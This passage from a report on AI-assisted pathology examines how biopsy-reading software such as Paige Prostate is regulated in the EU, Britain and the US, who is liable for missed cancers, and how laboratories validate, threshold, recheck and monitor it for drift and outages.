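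The General Data Protection Regulation could also limit automated reports, because it restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The restrictions are tighter for decisions that use health data, which generally require explicit consent or a specific legal basis. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A doctor who ends an investigation because of an automated normal report may be relying on it just as heavily, even if the hospital says that the report only informs the doctor's decision.

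### The British position

Great Britain still regulates in-vitro diagnostics under rules based on an older EU directive. These require outside assessment only for listed tests and tests that patients use at home. Biopsy software is not on the list, so a manufacturer can generally declare that its product complies and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency has proposed adopting classes like the EU's. It also accepts products with EU certification, and Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

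A program could therefore reach British laboratories on the manufacturer's own declaration, even if the EU would put it in class C and require a notified body to examine it. COBIx's developers seem to be aiming above that minimum, since they have shared their approach with both the MHRA and BSI, which assesses devices. Their protocol describes the study as the source of the safety data needed for regulatory approval. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

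British law appears to have no equivalent of the American signature rule. The requirement for a pathologist to sign out reports comes mainly from professional standards, laboratory accreditation and hospital policy. The Royal College of Pathologists supports AI as an aid to pathologists, but it does not license devices and could not ban automated reports by itself. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

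The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, published an evidence briefing on the Paige Prostate software in 2021. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* describes the software as an addition to standard care and gives no support for dropping the pathologist's review. The briefing makes no recommendation for or against use, and it was published before the NHS study of the software had begun.

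### What professional bodies mean by oversight

The Digital Pathology Association, whose members include companies that sell the technology, has made the strongest recent statement from a professional body. In it, Silberman and colleagues write that "all clinical AI applications require qualified pathologist oversight" and that AI should add to pathologists' expertise without replacing it. They also say that autonomous systems need different evidence from assistive ones, so they have at least considered software that reaches its own conclusions.

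Oversight can mean different things for different tasks. The statement approves of AI that helps with tasks whose results a pathologist can verify, such as counting cells, and of AI that predicts outcomes from features pathologists cannot readily assess. With the second kind, a pathologist can check that the tissue is suitable, the scan is sharp and the patient belongs to the group for which the software works, but cannot tell from the slide whether a ten-year risk score is right. A general duty of oversight is therefore weaker than a duty to examine the tissue and make the diagnosis.

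The College of American Pathologists influences practice mainly through accreditation, which many American laboratories seek even though federal law does not require it. To be accredited, laboratories must document that a test is clinically valid for its stated purpose. Accredited laboratories must still follow the federal rules, so the College could not waive the signature requirement for a laboratory with very accurate software.

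### Who answers for a missed cancer

The law on biopsies read with AI is largely untested, but general principles of negligence and product liability suggest how responsibility would be divided.

| | Assisted reading | Automated report |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist | Answers for a careless diagnosis, even if the software agreed | Has not seen the case, but may answer for approving or supervising the service |
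| Laboratory or hospital | Usually answers for its employees, and for poor training or installation | Answers for choosing the software, setting its threshold and deciding which cases it reports |
| Manufacturer | Answers for defects and inadequate warnings, but can point to the pathologist's final decision | Answers for defects and inadequate warnings, with no pathologist's decision to point to |

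When a pathologist using AI misses a cancer, a court would normally decide whether the mistake was negligent by comparing the pathologist's work with that of a competent colleague. Software could complicate this comparison. A pathologist who rejected a correct alert would leave a record of having had a second chance to find the cancer. One who accepted the software's wrong answer could argue that any reasonable colleague would have done the same, but that defence is weaker when the device's label requires a full independent evaluation.

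Patients often claim against an institution. In the NHS, hospital trusts are responsible for their employees' negligence, and a state scheme pays the compensation. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women developed cervical cancer after screeners reported their smears as negative. Experts disagreed about what the slides showed, but the Court of Appeal held the health authority liable because the screeners should have reported a smear as negative only if they were confident that it was.

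That standard is hard to apply to software. Those who adopt automated reporting accept a known error rate in advance, so a missed cancer does not prove that the product is defective. If a manufacturer truthfully states that its program detects 95% of abnormal specimens, a patient whose specimen is among the other 5% may struggle to show either a defect or negligence. The hospital could say that it chose a certified product and used it correctly. The patient might get no compensation, although the same miss by a pathologist could have led to a successful claim.

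A new EU directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Patients will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and in technically complex cases a court can presume a defect if one seems likely. Patients may still have trouble with claims when the software performed exactly as labelled.

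The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, because they are in the best position to manage the risk. This would give patients a clear party to sue and developers a financial reason to reduce errors. But hospitals also influence the error rate through their staining, scanners and choice of which patients' biopsies the software reports. A contract could divide the cost between developer and hospital without making the patient work out who was at fault.

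### Protection or formality

Silberman and colleagues and the FDA both rely on the pathologist as a safeguard. Pathologists consider the patient's history and can order more tests, whereas software may have only the image. In the experiments described earlier, pathologists also corrected many of the software's errors, even though its advice influenced them. A signature also benefits the patient by identifying a person who can explain the diagnosis and be held to account for it.

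COBIx's researchers argue that pathologists add little to the care of patients whose biopsies are normal, whereas their judgement on abnormal ones affects treatment. This is reasonable for biopsies that really are normal, but the software also classes some abnormal biopsies as normal, and a pathologist's review would matter most for those.

Other critics doubt that human review works as well as the rules assume. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A pathologist who must sign hundreds of software-written reports a day could be in that position. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people often can't provide the oversight that policies require. In his view, such policies create a false sense of security and shift responsibility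 from the institutions that adopt a system to the staff who operate it.

A pathologist's signature could become a formality because of the time needed to examine each specimen. At COBIx's minimum performance, the software would class about 3,275 of every 10,000 specimens as normal. A pathologist would need 109 hours to examine each of these for two minutes, which would use up most of the time that automated reporting was supposed to save. Looking at each for ten seconds before signing would take nine hours. Such a brief look might catch a large tumour, but it would probably miss the small abnormalities in otherwise normal tissue that IGUANA often missed.

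The American rule guards against this better than a signature requirement alone would, because the person who signs must also have examined the tissue. But it sets no minimum time, so a busy laboratory could technically comply with very brief examinations. Green proposes that institutions show that human oversight works before they rely on it. For biopsies, that would mean testing how many of the software's misses pathologists catch when they work as fast as they would in practice.

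## How laboratories check and monitor the software

Manufacturers test software before selling it, but each hospital connects it to its own scanners, stains and record systems, and those connections can fail too. In the Articulate Pro study, one hospital opened the Paige results from its laboratory information system, another linked the software to its specimen-tracking system, and the third sent images to the cloud once a day. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong at one of the three.

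### A safety assessment of Paige Prostate

NHS safety standards in England require a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To prepare one, a team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers traced a biopsy from the patient to the report. At each step, they asked what would happen if information was missing, unrequested, early, late or wrong, and they identified eight hazards.

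| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes a slide with cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Slide has cancer, but the marker points to benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Coloured map leaves out part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Coloured map includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
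| Coloured map shows only benign tissue as cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late or not at all | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The hospital encountered several of these hazards. In one patient, the software flagged a slide of benign, inflamed tissue as cancer, but another specimen from the same patient contained cancer, so the overall diagnosis was right. In another patient, it correctly flagged a slide but put its marker on benign tissue instead of the 0.6-millimetre cancer.

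Under the hospital's privacy rules, its system removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige and matched the results to patients afterwards. A matching error could give one patient another's result. To prevent this, the hospital's IT staff created a unique link for each patient's results.

The team had no counts of how often each failure occurred, so its ratings are judgements. It rated the probability of false alarms "low", defined as rare or remote, which now looks optimistic. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, the software wrongly flagged 35 of 192 benign cases (18%) across the second-read and concurrent-read phases. The rate per slide was lower, since each case has several slides, but "medium" would be easier to defend. On the team's scale, a "medium" rating would have made the overall risk "major", which requires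 further action.

The team listed five controls against missed cancers. The manufacturer's testing and the patient-specific links work without a pathologist. User training, an instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, and IHC all depend on one. The assessment therefore supports using the software as an assistant, but not leaving slides unread. The detailed evidence for each control was still to be added. Two of the assessment's seven authors worked for Paige, and another led Articulate Pro.

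### Validation on the laboratory's own slides

Before using software on patients' biopsies, a laboratory can test it on archived slides with known diagnoses. This local validation should catch a program that works well elsewhere but badly with the laboratory's own stains and scanners. The Antwerp laboratory tested its prostate program on 20 varied cases, and Deman and colleagues report that the results agreed completely with the original diagnoses and with those of pathologists affiliated with the manufacturer.

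Twenty cases are enough to reveal a gross failure, such as unreadable image files, but too few to measure accuracy. If a test on *n* randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 15% for 20 cases. Deman and colleagues considered 20 cases enough because their pathologists would still see every unaltered slide. They call for stricter validation of software that takes an active part in decisions.

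*Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice* gives the College of American Pathologists' minimum as 60 whole-slide images. That number may come from the College's scanner guideline, which *Digital transformation of pathology* describes as covering the validation of whole-slide imaging systems. Even if the software missed nothing on 60 abnormal slides, its true miss rate could still be 5%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99%, a laboratory would need about 300 abnormal slides without a miss, plus normal slides to measure false alarms.

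*Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* recommends calculating the sample size in advance and including rare diseases. A random sample of 300 abnormal slides may contain no examples of a rare disease, so the laboratory would have to add some and report those results separately. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends measuring the burden of false alerts and testing software for its intended use. If a program passed testing as a second read, the laboratory would therefore need to test it again before using it for rule-out.

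Articulate Pro's second-read phase also served as a larger local check, on 386 live cases. It tested the whole workflow, including the links between computer systems, which a check on archived slides may not cover. But it created extra work, and one hospital had to cut it short.

### Setting the threshold

If the threshold is badly chosen, the software can miss too much disease or send back so many normal slides that it saves little work. Some manufacturers adjust the threshold for each laboratory. Paige uses one fixed threshold for each version of its software, so all three Articulate Pro hospitals used the same one.

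A fixed threshold makes evidence from one hospital more relevant to another, but it doesn't guarantee the same performance. In the concurrent-read phase, the software wrongly flagged 7 of 67 benign cases at site A, 6 of 34 at site B and none of 26 at site C. It also missed the most abnormal cases at site C, 4 of 85, all ASAP. Lower scores at site C would explain both results, but so could chance or differences in how pathologists diagnose ASAP.

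A laboratory that can adjust the threshold should test it on local slides that were not used to choose it, because the threshold for BRAVE, the breast program, performed worse on later patients.

### Checking the images

The Paige safety assessment lists out-of-focus images as a reason software can miss a cancer. Folded or crushed tissue can have the same effect. For future use, Saraf and colleagues propose confirming that a slide is technically adequate before interpreting the AI output, and disregarding or deferring predictions from damaged or blurred areas. Their study did not test this proposal.

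In Articulate Pro, staff rescanned some poor images and excluded cases they could not fix. Relying on staff works when pathologists are looking at the slides anyway. Rule-out would need an automatic check of image quality, because nobody would otherwise notice a blurred image. Two research groups cited by Jia and colleagues suggest training a second network to find damaged areas and remove them from the analysis. But if it removed an area containing cancer, the main program might pass the rest of the slide, so a laboratory would also need to send heavily damaged slides to a pathologist.

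Image checks would prevent only some misses, since nearly all the slides that IGUANA missed had adequate images.

The laboratory also has to check that the software has analysed every specimen. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, a study of an earlier version of the Paige program, scanning and transfer faults left 15 patients with incomplete results. The analysis missed one of six specimens for eleven patients, two for two patients, and three for another two. If a laboratory issued a normal report whenever all the available results were normal, it could miss cancer in a specimen the software had not analysed.

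### When to release a normal report

A laboratory using rule-out must decide what evidence is enough to leave tissue unread. It could release each slide that the software classes as normal, or wait until all the patient's specimens have normal results. It could also require that the referring doctor reported no worrying symptoms and, for a bowel biopsy, that the endoscopist saw nothing suspicious.

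This invented example compares these rules. Suppose 1,000 patients each have three specimens, with one slide per specimen. Half the patients have only normal slides, a quarter have one abnormal slide, and a quarter have three. The software has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and its errors are independent. Worrying findings occur in 30% of patients with only normal slides and 75% of the others. Pathologists make no mistakes on the slides they read.

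| Rule for leaving slides unread | Unread slides, of 3,000 | Abnormal slides among them | Patients whose disease goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slide is normal | 1,650 (55%) | 50 | 13 |
| All the patient's slides are normal | 792 (26%) | 8 | 8 |
| All slides are normal and there is no worrying finding | 544 (18%) | 2 | 2 |

Requiring all slides to be normal mainly protects patients with disease in several places, because the software would have to miss all of it. For a patient with one abnormal slide, the rule helps only if the software raises a false alarm on another slide. In the example, it means reading 858 more slides to find disease in about five more patients.

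With the clinical condition added, pathologists read another 248 slides and find disease in about six more patients. This is the better use of their time here because symptoms provide information the software doesn't have. The advantage would shrink if worrying findings were nearly as common in patients without disease as in those with it, or if doctors often left them off the request form.

The IGUANA review also gives some support to the clinical condition. Requiring the whole case to be normal would probably have prevented few of the 15 harmful misses, because the reviewers had already taken the patients' other biopsies into account. A rule about persistent diarrhoea could have prevented the five misses that involved microscopic colitis.

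For biopsies, these rules are still proposals. Cervical screening is a partial precedent, because laboratories could not use AutoPap on slides they had designated as high risk.

### Rechecking released reports

If nobody reads the slides behind an automated report, the laboratory can estimate its error rate only by rechecking some reports later. Suppose a share *r* of the reports is wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen reports contain no errors is:

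(1 − *r*)ⁿ

The chance of finding no errors in *n* rechecked reports falls to 5% when the true error rate is about 3/*n*. A laboratory that finds none can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3/*n*.

The table applies this to a laboratory that releases 2,000 automated reports a year, assuming that each report would have taken a pathologist two minutes and that a recheck also takes two minutes. Automation therefore saves 67 hours a year before any rechecks.

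| Reports rechecked | Error rate excluded if no errors are found | Wrong reports a year at that rate | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | Above 3% | 60 | 63 |
| 200 (10%) | Above 1.5% | 30 | 60 |
| 500 (25%) | Above 0.6% | 12 | 50 |
| 1,000 (50%) | Above 0.3% | 6 | 33 |

Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, more than the number of reports the laboratory releases in a year. At 200 checks a year, this would take 15 years, and the laboratory would probably have changed its software or scanners by then.

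Even these limits hold only if pathologists recognise every error. If they noticed only 80% of wrong reports, 200 checks that found no error would rule out only error rates above about 1.9%. They might also search less carefully if they knew that the software had called every slide normal. Mixing the slides unmarked into the ordinary queue would reduce this problem. More careful rechecks would take longer, and 200 checks at four minutes each would reduce the saving to 53 hours.

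The number of slides checked matters more than the percentage. *Using digital pathology to standardize and automate histological evaluations of environmental samples*, which concerns tissue from environmental research rather than patients, notes that there is no set share to recheck. It suggests that rechecking 20% is easy for 100 slides, whereas even 5% is burdensome for 100,000. The 5% check is much more informative, because finding no errors in 5,000 slides would rule out an error rate above 0.06%, while finding none in 20 would rule out only a rate above about 15%.

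Sampling is good at detecting common errors, but rare, serious errors are much harder to find. If one report in ten were wrong, the rate that COBIx's minimum negative predictive value would allow, 200 checks should find about 20 errors. If 1% of reports were wrong and one in 100 of those missed a cancer, the laboratory would issue such a report about once every five years, but 200 checks a year would find one only about once every 50 years.

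If ten laboratories each rechecked 200 reports without finding an error, they could pool their results to exclude an average error rate above 0.15%. But an average of 0.15% could mean that one laboratory had an error rate of 1.5% and the other nine had none.

A laboratory could also recheck the released slides that scored closest to the threshold. This should find more errors per hour than random checks, as AutoPap was meant to do by selecting slides for a second reading. But it would not measure the overall error rate, and it would miss diseases that the software confidently mistakes for normal tissue, so the laboratory would still need some random checks.

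### Detecting changes in performance

Software that passed its local validation can become less accurate when its inputs change, even if the program stays the same. This change in inputs is called drift, and it can happen when the laboratory buys a new scanner, changes its stain supplier or starts serving a clinic with different patients. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends monitoring performance after such changes and after software updates.

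In an experiment by Olsson and colleagues, changing only the scanner raised their prostate program's error rate above the tolerated level. Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues, cited by Jia and colleagues, found that staining affected their prostate program more than the scanner did. A laboratory that revalidated its software only after buying a scanner could therefore miss the effects of a change in staining, which may be larger.

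The simplest measure to monitor is the share of slides flagged. If the software usually flags 160 of 400 slides a week, random variation would normally keep the count between about 140 and 180, so a drop to 120 would be a clear warning. But if about 160 slides a week were abnormal and the miss rate tripled from 1% to 3%, the software would flag only about three fewer, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation.

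Rescanning the same reference slides every week would be more sensitive to changes in the scanner, because the tissue and stain would stay the same. To detect a change in staining, technicians would have to cut and stain new sections from the same block of tissue and compare the scores. Neither check would detect a change in the mix of patients.

Silberman and colleagues recommend validating the scanner and the AI separately, and comparing scanners directly to show whether results from one apply to another. Separate tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure, but the laboratory still needs to test the complete system, because a scanner and a program that each work well alone can work badly together.

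The *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes* (2025) guidance also calls for continuing monitoring, though its recommendations cover digital pathology in general. Jia and colleagues propose a more detailed system for AI, which would compare new images with the training data and record every disagreement between pathologist and software, with the reason for it. They had not built it when they published their assessment. It would also lose much of its value under rule-out, because the unread slides would have no pathologist's diagnosis to compare with the software's.

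### Reporting incidents

Monitoring detects only the failures that someone has decided to measure, but incident reports can reveal others. In an earlier study of Paige Prostate, a pathologist first recognised a cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing the software's output. The software had correctly flagged the slide, but its marker pointed to benign tissue. A count of slide-level errors would have marked the software as correct and missed its part in the pathologist's mistake.

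Paige has since added a map of all suspicious areas to the versions sold in Britain and Europe. Jia and colleagues therefore consider the hazard less serious, but say they would have to reassess it if pathologists began to rely on the marker and stopped searching the rest of the slide. Staff would need to report near misses as well as harm. To reconstruct how the software had influenced a decision, the laboratory would need to keep the image, the software version, the output and both of the pathologist's diagnoses.

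An error in an automated report may be discovered only when the patient has another biopsy, as happened with some of the pathologists' own errors in Seoul. If the patient never has another biopsy, the error might never be recorded, so a low number of recorded incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

### When the system is down

Pathologists using Paige Prostate can read slides without it if the results don't arrive, so the safety assessment rates a late result as a negligible harm. Articulate Pro excluded 14 of 1,660 cases (0.8%) because the AI or its connections were unavailable or slides had not uploaded. The researchers did not systematically record downtime, so this figure does not measure how often the system failed.

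The laboratory in Antwerp put the AI traffic on a separate server, so a fault or long queue in the AI system should not stop pathologists from opening slides.

The fallback is harder if a laboratory has reduced its staff because of rule-out. Suppose it receives 500 slides a day, leaves 20% unread and employs enough pathologists to read the other 400. Each day without the software adds 100 slides to the backlog. After a five-day outage, the pathologists would be more than a day behind and would have to catch up while still reading new slides.

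The screen also has to show a failed analysis differently from a normal result. When Paige Prostate finds nothing suspicious, it displays only a short message saying so. If a missing result looked similar, or a release system treated it as normal, a computer fault could cause a false negative. The safest default is to send any slide without a completed analysis to a pathologist.
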